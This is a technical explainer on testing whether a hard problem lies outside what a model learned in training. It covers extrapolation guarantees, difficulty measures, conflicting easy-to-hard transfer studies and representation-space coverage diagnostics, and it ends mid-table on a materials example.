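# Testing whether a hard problem lies outside the structure a model learned in training

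## What extrapolation guarantees assume and what a diagnostic has to decide

Easy-to-hard generalization is the performance of a machine-learning model on hard problems after training only on easier ones. It matters because people tend to lack reliable answers to the problems where they most want a model's help. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that labels for hard data cost more and contain more mistakes. On some specialised physics questions, people who hold a PhD or are studying for one get as many as 40% wrong. So a developer trains a model on questions with reliable answers, then asks it a much harder question and has nobody available who can check the answer. Someone, here called the overseer, still has to decide whether to rely on it.

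Mathematicians met a large case of this in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems, and withdrew three for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the part without Lean proofs, where readers have only the written argument to check.

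Experimental results conflict on how well training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that it recovers most of the benefit of training on hard problems, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that transfer shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. The overseer can't tell from a benchmark average whether the model will succeed on one particular problem, and wants a test to run beforehand, without the answer. Theory guarantees success on some such problems, but only under assumptions about how they relate to the training problems. A diagnostic is a way to check whether those assumptions hold.

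### Different from training, or absent from it

The support of a training distribution is the region of inputs where that distribution has positive probability. An input outside that region is out of support. Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a looser term that covers inputs drawn from any other distribution, even if they fall within the support.

Consider a model that learns addition from a training distribution in which 90% of sums have two digits and 10% have three. If the test reverses these proportions, it is OOD, even though training covered both kinds of sum. Each kind is at most nine times as common in the test as in training, so the model's average error on the test is at most nine times its average error over the training distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of shift as tractable because rigorous guarantees exist wherever the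 ratio of test density to training density has an upper limit. Four-digit sums have zero training density, so if the test includes them, the ratio has no limit and the argument gives no bound on the model's error.

More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail even when the support contains infinitely many inputs, because all of them may lie outside the region where two candidate rules give different answers.

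A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the rule that maps inputs to answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call such shifts label-preserving and give the example of going from handwritten to typed characters. Longer sums are also a covariate shift, because the rules of addition don't change. A model can still become less accurate under such a shift. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened an image classifier's test photographs by increasing factors. Brightening didn't change the correct labels, but accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a factor of 2 and 38% at a factor of 4.

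### A table with one empty cell

A four-cell table can illustrate the difficulty of extrapolating beyond the support of the training data. A rule f takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and the training data include three of the four possible combinations.

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 1 | 4 |
| x1 = 1 | 3 | ? |

If f is additive, meaning that each input contributes its own amount regardless of the other, then switching x1 on adds 2, switching x2 on adds 3, and f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If f also has an interaction term, c·x1·x2, the missing answer is 6 + c. At least one input is 0 in every training case, so the term is always 0 there, and no number of repeated measurements can determine c. For example, the three known values fit the additive rule, but they fit equally well a rule in which x1 triples the result and x2 quadruples it, which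 gives f(1,1) = 12, or c = 6.

Each value of each coordinate appears in training, but the pair (1,1) does not. Netanyahu and colleagues call inputs like this out-of-combination, a special case of out of support. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) studies the same pattern, in which training covers each feature separately but may not cover the features jointly. In an experiment in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), a network learned to draw images containing two sprites (small figures), one in each of two slots. The training images included every sprite in every slot, but only alongside one fixed base sprite in the other slot, which is the layout of the table above with more rows and columns. The network matched the training images almost perfectly but failed on new pairs of familiar sprites.

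Additivity here is a structural assumption, a claim about the rule's form that determines the rule's values where there are no training data. Some such assumption is necessary because training data alone cannot single out one continuation, which *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves for a general setting. The assumption can be weaker than additivity. For example, assuming only that c lies between −2 and 2 gives an interval from 4 to 8. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses bounds like these to choose the prediction that does best in the worst case they allow.

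The claim can also be about the noise. *Engression* (2023) considers rules that act on an input after random noise has been added to it. The noise sometimes pushes inputs near the edge of the training range just past it, so the scatter of their answers gives some information about the rule beyond the edge. A method that fits only the average answer discards this information, so its extrapolation depends entirely on its assumptions about the rule.

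### What a guarantee looks like

An extrapolation guarantee is a theorem that bounds error outside the training data, given a structural assumption. The table gives a simple example. Suppose the model is additive and each of its three training answers is off by at most ε. Its answer for (1,1) is the sum of two of those answers minus the third, so if f is also additive, that answer is off by at most 3ε. If f has an interaction term, the error can reach 3ε + |c|, and even perfect training accuracy would not reduce the |c|.

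Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a general theorem for rules that are sums of arbitrary functions of separate groups of features. The theorem requires that the distribution of each individual feature shift little between training and test, and that the covariance of the features be well-conditioned (roughly, that no feature can nearly be predicted from the others in the training data). A variant of the table shows the reason for the second condition. Suppose training had shown only f(0,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 6. Additivity then implies that changing both inputs from 0 to 1 adds 5, but it doesn't determine how much each input contributes, so f(1,0) could be anything, even though the rule is additive and every coordinate value has appeared in training. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, and note that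 without further assumptions on the shift, even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the support.

Netanyahu and colleagues extrapolate beyond the training range by rewriting the query as a new combination of familiar parts. If the training inputs run from 0 to 10 and the query is 13, it can be written as an anchor, 9, plus a difference, 4. The anchor is a training input, and many pairs of training inputs differ by 4 (3 and 7, for instance), so only the pairing of that anchor with that difference is new. Their model maps the difference to one vector and the anchor to another, and predicts the inner product of the two. This form is exact for some rules. For squaring, (9 + 4)² = 9² + 2·9·4 + 4² = 169, which is the inner product of (1, 8, 16), from the difference, and (81, 9, 1), from the anchor.

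Their theorem needs three things. The true rule must have this inner-product form, with vectors of a fixed length and outputs no larger than a constant M. Training must cover enough combinations of anchors and differences, with a constant κ that grows as that coverage thins. And the vectors must vary in every dimension over the well-covered combinations, by an amount that a constant σ measures. Once the training error (mean squared error) is below σ²/(4κ), the theorem gives

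$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} \times \kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right).$$

By definition, κ is at least 3. With κ = 3 and M = σ = 1, the multiplier is 9 × 65 = 585, so the bound is loose, but it is still useful if the training error is small enough. The first condition is the main concern. A rule that squares numbers up to 10 and returns 100 for everything larger produces the same training data as plain squaring. No measurement between 0 and 10 could exclude this rule, so the theorem's exclusion of it rests on assumption.

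Distance from the training data has little to do with whether extrapolation can be guaranteed. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that generalization is possible to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution, provided an assumption fixes how the candidate functions continue beyond the training support. For example, if a rule is known to be linear, two exact points determine its value a million units away. The empty cell in the table is only one step from two filled cells, but they don't determine its value.

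### Inside and outside the training structure

The training structure is the set of problems whose answers are fixed by the training data together with a stated structural assumption. In the table, (1,1) is inside the structure under additivity but outside it if c can vary, even though the training examples are the same. A problem is therefore "outside" only relative to a specified training set and assumption.

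Even when a problem lies inside the structure, the answer can be wrong because the assumption may be false. For example, additivity fixes the answer at 6 even if the truth is 12. A diagnostic therefore has to decide whether the answer follows from the data under the assumption, and whether the assumption holds for this problem. The model may also have learned some other rule that fits the same data.

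In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on yes-or-no inputs with part of the input space held out. They proved for some simple architectures, and found in experiments with encoder-only Transformers, that training tends towards the fit of lowest degree, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. On the table, such a network would drop the interaction term and answer 6, but this tendency has no bearing on whether 6 is correct. One of their examples is majority vote among three voters, with votes coded +1 and −1, where the first two never both vote −1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2, which agrees with the majority on every training case. When the first two vote −1 and the third votes +1, it returns +1, although the majority voted −1.

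The bias toward lowest-degree fits isn't dependable either. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that Transformers may not learn the lowest-degree fit when the inputs are plain integers. Sometimes departing from that fit helps. In an experiment in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a Transformer learned to report whether all of 20 bits were 1, from data in which the last five bits were always 1. A lowest-degree fit would ignore those five bits and give the wrong answer when the 0 was among them. The Transformer scored 100% on such test cases.

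Models also fail on inputs well inside the structure they learned. One of the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those errors don't depend on any assumption about structure.

With language models, it can be unclear what counts as the training set. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, its earlier training on a large body of general text. If so, a problem far from the easy examples may be close to something in the pretraining data.

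### The diagnostics and their errors

Coverage diagnostics measure how well the training data cover the region around the hard problem. Decomposition splits the problem into subtasks with checkable answers and tests the model on those. A difficulty ladder is a series of generated problem sets that have known answers and get progressively harder, so the overseer can see where the model starts to fail.

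A diagnostic can go wrong in two ways. It gives a false assurance when it passes a problem that the model then fails, and the overseer faces the consequences of acting on a wrong answer. If it flags a problem that the model then solves, that is a false alarm, and either a good answer goes unused or experts spend time confirming it. Expert time is scarce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes how long it takes to review hundreds of papers, and the three withdrawals all resulted from a single sign error.

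The right balance between false assurances and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. If a false assurance does harm L and a false alarm does harm H, relying on the model makes sense only if its chance of failure is below H/(H + L). When L is twenty times H, that threshold is a little under 5%.

A diagnostic that perfectly flags every unfamiliar input can still make both errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers by telling it which images were OOD. When the OOD images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most runs, because those errors were on ordinary images. When the OOD images were altered, for example by blurring or brightening, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

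An overseer is also more likely to notice a false alarm than a false assurance. Experts discover a false alarm when they check a flagged answer and find it correct. Nobody routinely checks the answers that pass, so false assurances can accumulate unnoticed, and their rate has to be measured on problems with known answers.

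## Deciding in what sense a problem is harder

The overseer first has to say in what sense the problem is harder, because an extrapolation guarantee covers only a particular kind of change between the training problems and the test problem. Dong and Ma's theorem, for example, covers new combinations of familiar features when the rule is a sum. No theorem covers difficulty in general. An addition problem can be harder because it has more digits, is in base 8, or is embedded in a long story, and each of these changes requires a separate structural assumption.

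### Ways to measure difficulty

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty across four sets of questions. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the type of thinking required (from remembering a fact up to evaluating), the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on the average probability that smaller language models assign to the correct answer. For nearly all of these measures, Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, was less accurate on harder questions. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure can easily be average by another.

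Some measures also require the correct answer, which the overseer doesn't have.

| Measure | What it requires | Can the overseer get it for an unsolved problem? |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | A syllabus that includes the problem | Rarely |
| Expert rating | Someone who knows the field | Yes, as an opinion |
| Number of steps | A worked solution | Only as an estimate |
| Question length | The question | Yes |
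| Answer length | The correct answer | No |
| Success rate of many models | The correct answer and many models' attempts | No |

The success rates of many models, in the last row, are the most direct evidence of which problems are hard for models. They can rank the training problems and any test problems with known answers, but they can't rank the target.

### Item response theory

A raw success rate depends on who tried the question. If only strong models attempt it, it looks easy. Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as the SAT, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. In its one-parameter form, also called the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

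$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

A model of ability 1 has a 1/(1 + e²) chance, or about 0.12, of correctly answering a question of difficulty 3. For a question of difficulty 1, the chance is 0.5. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so a difficulty of 3 has meaning only relative to the questions and models that produced the scale.

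Versions with more parameters allow for lucky guesses, or for some questions separating strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. On a question with four options, a guessing floor of 0.25 would raise the 0.12 above to about 0.34. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that the one-parameter model, with or without a guessing floor, worked best on its data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* uses the plain version because the richer ones gave strange rankings. For example, a four-parameter model put questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because different parameter values could fit the same failures.

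The data can come from people or from models. Ding and colleagues rated mathematics competition problems by the percentage of students who solved them. For programming contests and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a chess rating system that allows a player's skill to change over time. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* ranks questions using only the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. The order of the questions hardly changed when the analysis used a random quarter of the models. The ranking also held for two newer models that were not used to produce it, as both became less accurate from the easiest questions to the hardest.

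These rankings often disagree with human ones. For models, a third-grade science question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth of its dataset, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest tenth. The number of steps has a rank correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 among grade-school arithmetic problems (1 would be perfect agreement), but −0.08 among competition mathematics problems. Answer length has a higher correlation on the competition problems, 0.56, but its correlation is −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. An overseer who uses steps or length as a stand-in for difficulty should therefore check it on solved problems of the same kind.

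A question can also look hard because its answer key is wrong. The same study found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of the arithmetic problems, just under 4% of that group.

### Easy training, hard tests

In their main experiment, Hase and colleagues split each dataset into easy and hard questions according to one measure at a time. For GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic set, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six to eleven. They put eight or ten example questions with answers into Llama 2's prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested the model on hard questions only. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones delivered:

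$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with easy examples} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with hard examples} - \text{accuracy with none}}$$

If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the share recovered is 80%.

The estimates ranged from about 70% to 100%. High-school science and mathematics questions recovered 97% of the benefit of college ones, and short arithmetic problems recovered 79% of the benefit of long ones. The share fell when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test was wider. With college questions as the test, it was 74% for eighth-grade science examples and 57% for third-grade ones.

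Some of these figures are very uncertain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, the estimated recovery was 72%, with a 95% margin of 93 percentage points either way, which is compatible with no recovery. The ratio is unstable when hard examples help only a little, because its denominator is the gain from those examples.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. It sorts the questions in each of six datasets by model difficulty and divides them into ten equal bins. The experimenters fine-tuned a model by continuing its training on the questions in one bin, tested it on the other nine, and recorded how much its accuracy had changed from before fine-tuning. They did this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

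| Dataset | Questions | Models used for ranking | Questions per bin (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 |
| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 756 | 4,433 | 76 |

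Gains were largest in neighbouring bins, shrank with distance, and could eventually turn into losses. A model trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions improved on nearby bins, but the benefit had largely faded by the middle of the difficulty scale. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also poor, and training on the hardest BBH questions made a model worse on easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models hardly at all. On ARC, the gain was close to zero everywhere.

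### Why the two studies disagree

The 2026 study's main explanation is how difficulty was measured. If human ratings are a poor guide to what models find hard, then a "hard" set chosen by school grade contains many questions that are easy for models, and transfer to it will look good. This is plausible but incomplete, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their seventh measure, which comes from models.

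The studies also differ in the size of the gap between easy and hard problems. Ten bins allow a jump from the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth, whereas Hase and colleagues often compared the bottom 30% with the top 30%. The studies partly agree on the effect of this gap, since the recovered share also fell in the older study when third-grade questions replaced eighth-grade ones.

The model's starting point probably matters more than either paper's headline suggests. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, without further training to follow instructions. It solved 4.8% of the GSM8K problems without examples and 56% with eight examples of mixed difficulty. Much of that gain must come from the model starting to use abilities it already had. The newer study used models already trained to follow instructions, so there was little of this easy improvement left to gain.

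A model's accuracy before training can greatly change the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose easy training brings a model to 56% on hard questions and hard training brings it to 58%. If the model started at 40%, easy training recovered 16 of the 18 points gained from hard training, or 89%. If it started at 57%, easy training made it one point worse. The trained models are equally accurate in both cases, but the first result would be reported as strong transfer and the second as harm. Hase and colleagues included an instruction-trained version of Llama 2 among their extra models, so the contrast between the studies is not complete.

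The training method could also account for some of the losses. Hase and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt, or trained lightly on 160 questions. The newer study changed all of a model's parameters over five passes through a bin, which can damage the model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so the experimenters replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written. Such damage would not by itself explain why transfer gets worse with distance, so it casts less doubt on that part of the finding than on the losses.

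Two of the six datasets provide less evidence about easy-to-hard generalization than they seem to. On ARC the gains were near zero even in neighbouring bins, so the models learned almost nothing in training that could have transferred. The MATH questions, including those in the "easiest" bin, all come from level 5, the hardest of that dataset's five human-assigned levels, so the result doesn't test transfer from the lower levels.

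Hase and colleagues used both human and model-based measures on the same model with the same training methods, but not with ten narrow bins or a ranking from thousands of models. To find out why the two studies' results differ, someone would have to start from one study's set-up and change one design choice at a time until it matched the other's, which neither study did. For now the safest conclusion is that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. The overseer also can't get a probability of success on the target from either result. A model trained on easy problems can recover 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones and still fail most hard problems, or it can gain nothing from the easy training because it could already solve the hard problems.

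### Solvers and reward models

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3. The solver writes solutions, and the reward model scores them by judging whether each step is correct. They expected the reward model to do better than the solver on levels 4 and 5, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

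Later work cites this paper as evidence that solvers may not transfer from easy problems to hard ones while reward models do, but its evidence on solvers is weaker than that. A 34-billion-parameter solver trained only on easy problems scored 32.2% on a test of all five difficulty levels, against 35.4% for one trained on everything. When smaller solvers were compared on levels 4 and 5 alone, the one trained on easy problems scored 14.9% and the one trained on everything scored 13.7%. The easy-trained solver did no worse on these hard problems, but both solvers failed about six in seven of them.

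When the reward model weighted the votes among 1,024 attempted solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% accuracy over all levels, compared with 46.0% for a simple majority vote among 256. Sun and colleagues found that the weighting helped most on the harder problems. On a set of programming problems, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

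Training the solver further with the reward model gave a weaker result on hard problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, of which the solver got 32 right before this training and 39 after.

Whether a reward model transfers to harder problems could depend on what makes them harder. If a hard solution is a longer chain of familiar steps, little in it is new to a reward model that judges one step at a time. If a step uses an unfamiliar theorem, the reward model has no more training on it than the solver has. Sun and colleagues didn't separate these cases, and the MATH difficulty levels don't distinguish them.

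### Different changes can produce the same score

The Rasch model's one-parameter formula assumes that the same questions are hardest for every model, since raising a question's difficulty lowers every model's chance of solving it. Suppose 100 models attempt a 12-digit sum and a short sum in base 8, and 12 of them solve each. With complete data, the difficulty estimate depends only on how many models succeeded, so both sums get the same difficulty, even if no model solved both. A model that has learned to carry digits reliably but was not trained on base 8 might solve nearly every long sum and none of the base 8 sums, but the formula would predict the same chance of success on both.

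Human scales of difficulty also combine several changes. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort mathematics problems into five levels. Level 1 problems apply a basic rule in one or two steps, level 3 problems need a plan that links several steps or concepts, and level 5 problems call for reasoning from axioms, sometimes with a proof or a counterexample. As the level rises, the problems require more steps, different concepts and a different kind of answer.

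Chen and colleagues trained each model on a single difficulty level, rewarding it for correct final answers. On level 5 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on level 5 scored 64%, and one trained on level 1 scored 52%. But the first model had trained on those same problems. On a separate test, the scores were 52.5% and 50%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 problems per level, so the models probably differed by a single problem.

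A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed a clearer gap on the separate test. It solved 22.5% of the level 5 problems before this training, 32.5% after training on level 1, and 47.5% after training on level 5. By Hase and colleagues' formula, easy training recovered 40% of the benefit. The figures are probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues used the same test to choose which version of each model to report. The figures also don't show whether longer solutions, new concepts or the demand for proofs caused the shortfall, and an overseer would need to know that before applying the 40% to another problem.

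### Writing down what changes

A list of specific changes is more useful to the overseer than one difficulty score. Suppose a model was trained on arithmetic word problems with two or three steps, and the target problem is to find a formula for a savings account's balance after n years, with monthly deposits, yearly percentage interest and a fixed fee. The comparison might look like this.

| Property | Training problems | Target | Change |
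|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2 to 3 | About 9 (estimate) | Outside the range |
| Operations | Add, subtract, multiply, divide | The same, plus powers | New concept |
| Percentages and fees | Each appears, never together | Together | New combination |
| Question length | 20 to 80 words | 60 words | None |
| Answer | One number | A formula | New type |

1. Write down the training set, including any pretraining data that probably contain similar problems. If nobody knows what the pretraining data contain, record that.
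2. List the properties that could affect the answer or the way to reach it. Give the range of each property in training and its value in the target, and mark estimates as estimates. The number of steps in an unsolved problem is always an estimate.
3. Check the properties in pairs as well as singly. Each value may be familiar when the combination is not, as with the empty cell in the table of 0s and 1s.
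4. For every change, write the structural assumption that would carry the rule across it. For the extra steps, it might be that each operation works the same way wherever it occurs in a solution. For powers, examples of the four basic operations are no help unless the model already knows that a power is repeated multiplication. If no assumption can be found for a change, treat the target as outside the training structure.
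5. Look for solved problems that differ from the training set in only one of the listed ways, or generate some, and test the model on each group separately. In the savings example, one group would have nine steps but no powers, and another would have powers but only three steps.

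## Measuring whether training data cover a problem in representation space

Coverage diagnostics turn each problem into a vector (a row of numbers) and compare the target problem's vector with those of the training problems. This doesn't require a list of changes, which can include only the properties that somebody thought of.

The overseer first chooses an encoder and uses it to turn the training problems and the target into vectors. The overseer then computes a score for how far the target's vector lies from the training vectors. The overseer also computes this score for some training problems left out of the comparison set, and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. The target counts as uncovered if its score exceeds the threshold. The choice of encoder, score, left-out problems or threshold can change the result.

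### Choosing the encoder

The encoder is often part of the model itself. Each layer of a neural network produces a vector for an input, and the space of these vectors is a representation space. Diagnostics for image classifiers typically use the penultimate layer, just before the output. A language model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so the overseer also has to combine the token vectors, for example by averaging them over the text of the problem.

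The encoder determines which problems count as neighbours. Suppose a model predicts properties of chemical compounds and its training data contain no magnesium. If the encoder gives each element its own coordinate, with a 1 for that element and 0 for the rest, magnesium is √2 away from every other element, so the distances don't show which elements in the training data are most like it. If the encoder instead records chemical properties and the element's place in the periodic table, magnesium is close to calcium.

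The neighbours that matter most are those that influenced the model's answer. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a 2020 theorem by Domingos about models trained by gradient descent. Under Domingos's theorem, a trained model's output for a new input is its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example's weight depends on how well its gradient (how much the output would change with each of the model's parameters) aligns with the gradient of the new input. For a model that computes w·x² with one parameter w, the gradient is x². The inputs 3 and −3 are six units apart, but both have gradient 9, and the model gives them the same output whatever the value of w. A large language model's gradient has billions of entries, so comparing a layer's vectors instead takes less compute, though it may give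 different neighbours.

### Three scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector z is from the mean μ of the training vectors, relative to how much those vectors vary in that direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the training mean is (0,0) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1. The points (4,0) and (0,4) are both 4 units from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(16/4) = 2 and √(16/1) = 4. The second point is more unusual because the training vectors vary less in its direction. If the training problems fall into known types, the score can use a separate mean for each type and take the smallest distance.

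The nearest-neighbour distance ignores the mean and looks only at the closest training vectors:

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector to z. With k = 1, a single stray training problem can make a target look covered, so a larger k is safer. *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials* uses the 10 nearest neighbours to assess new materials, and needs no measurements of the property that the model predicts.

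Kernel density estimation places a small hill, called a kernel, on each of the n training vectors and adds up their heights at z. With Gaussian hills of width h (the bandwidth) in d dimensions, the density is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

A low density means poor coverage.

These scores can disagree. Suppose 100 training vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 10. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every training vector has a distance of √2. By this score, the centre is better covered than the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance gives the opposite ranking, because the closest training vector is 10 units from the centre, while neighbours on the circle are only about 0.6 apart. Kernel density with a bandwidth of 1 also ranks the centre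 lower, at practically zero compared with about 0.006 on the circle. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a circle to illustrate the same problem with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training data, which includes the empty middle.

The density score detects the empty centre only with a suitable bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 10, the hills overlap so much that the density at the centre is about 30% higher than on the circle. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* describes a method by Zeni and colleagues that avoids a single bandwidth by choosing a number of neighbours for each test point and deriving the density from the volume they occupy. The resulting densities correlate with the errors of models that predict the energies and forces of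 atoms.

Mahalanobis distance can also flag problems that nearest-neighbour distance misses. In the four-cell table of 0s and 1s, suppose each of the three filled cells has one training example. The empty cell at (1,1) passes a nearest-neighbour test because it is 1 unit from its nearest training example, as is each training example. But its Mahalanobis distance is about 2.8, twice that of any training example, because the two inputs are never both 1 in training. Still, no score can determine the missing answer, which depends on the interaction term.

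Coverage therefore needs a structural assumption too, usually that nearby problems have similar answers. Suppose the true rule and the model each change by at most L per unit of distance, and the model is off by ε on a training problem at distance d from the target. Then the model's error on the target is at most ε + 2Ld. With L = 3, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the bound is 3.1. This bound is hard to apply because the overseer rarely knows L. L can also be large, since adding "not" to a question may barely move its vector but reverse the correct answer.

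### Setting the threshold

The squared Mahalanobis distance of the training vectors averages to the number of coordinates, so a distance should be judged relative to that number. A value of 700 is extreme for vectors with 2 coordinates but ordinary for vectors with 768. There must also be more training vectors than coordinates. Otherwise Σ has no inverse, and the overseer has to simplify the vectors first.

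The usual solution is to compare the target with held-out training data. A training vector scored against a set that contains it would look too well covered, because its nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance 0. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) measures each training observation against all the others and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances. If the encoder learned from the same problems, it is better to hold some out from its training as well, because a network can represent problems it has trained on differently from new ones.

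A 95th-percentile threshold flags about one in twenty problems that come from the training distribution itself. It shows that a problem is unusual, which may or may not mean that the model will fail. Schultz and colleagues tie the threshold to the model's errors instead. They test the model on groups of materials that are increasingly unlike the training data, and calculate for each group

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma_y} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

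where yᵢ are the true values, ŷᵢ the predictions and ȳ the average true value. Always predicting ȳ would give a ratio of exactly 1. As *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) explains, a group counts as out of domain if the model does worse on it than a naive model. The density cutoff that best separates the two kinds of group then applies to new materials whose true values nobody knows.

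Schultz and colleagues use groups because the error on a single case can be small by luck. They found that low density generally went with large errors, and the method worked for most of the datasets and models they tried. The method requires known answers for problems well outside the training data. The overseer may have these answers for moderately hard problems, but not for problems like the target.

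### Coverage in over 700 materials tasks

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) provides a large test of whether coverage explains when models succeed and fail. In each of over 700 tasks, a model trained without one group of materials, such as all compounds that contain oxygen or all crystals with a certain symmetry, and then predicted that group's properties. The data came from three databases with between 76,000 and about a million entries, and the models ranged from ensembles of decision trees to a graph neural network called ALIGNN. Most of the analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

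Accuracy, measured by R², was surprisingly high. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the test group's average, and negative for worse ones. When training data from the Materials Project database left out one element, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of tasks, and XGBoost, a tree-based model, did so in 68%. Accuracy was even higher when the training data left out a crystal symmetry. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing every cubic crystal leaves many near-copies in the training data.

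The models failed mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and none of the chemical attributes that Kangming Li and colleagues tried explained why. For example, fluorine and oxygen attract electrons strongly, but so do chlorine and bromine, which ALIGNN predicted well.

To examine coverage, they then used UMAP, an algorithm that maps long vectors to points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. They estimated the kernel density of the training materials at each test material's position on the plane and counted test materials with a density below 0.001 as uncovered. The vectors came from ALIGNN, except in the last row of the table, where they were the chemical and structural descriptors that XGBoost uses.

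| Missing from training | Database | Test materials covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | Much lower R² on the uncovered 24% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | R² above 0.9 if covered, near 0 if not |
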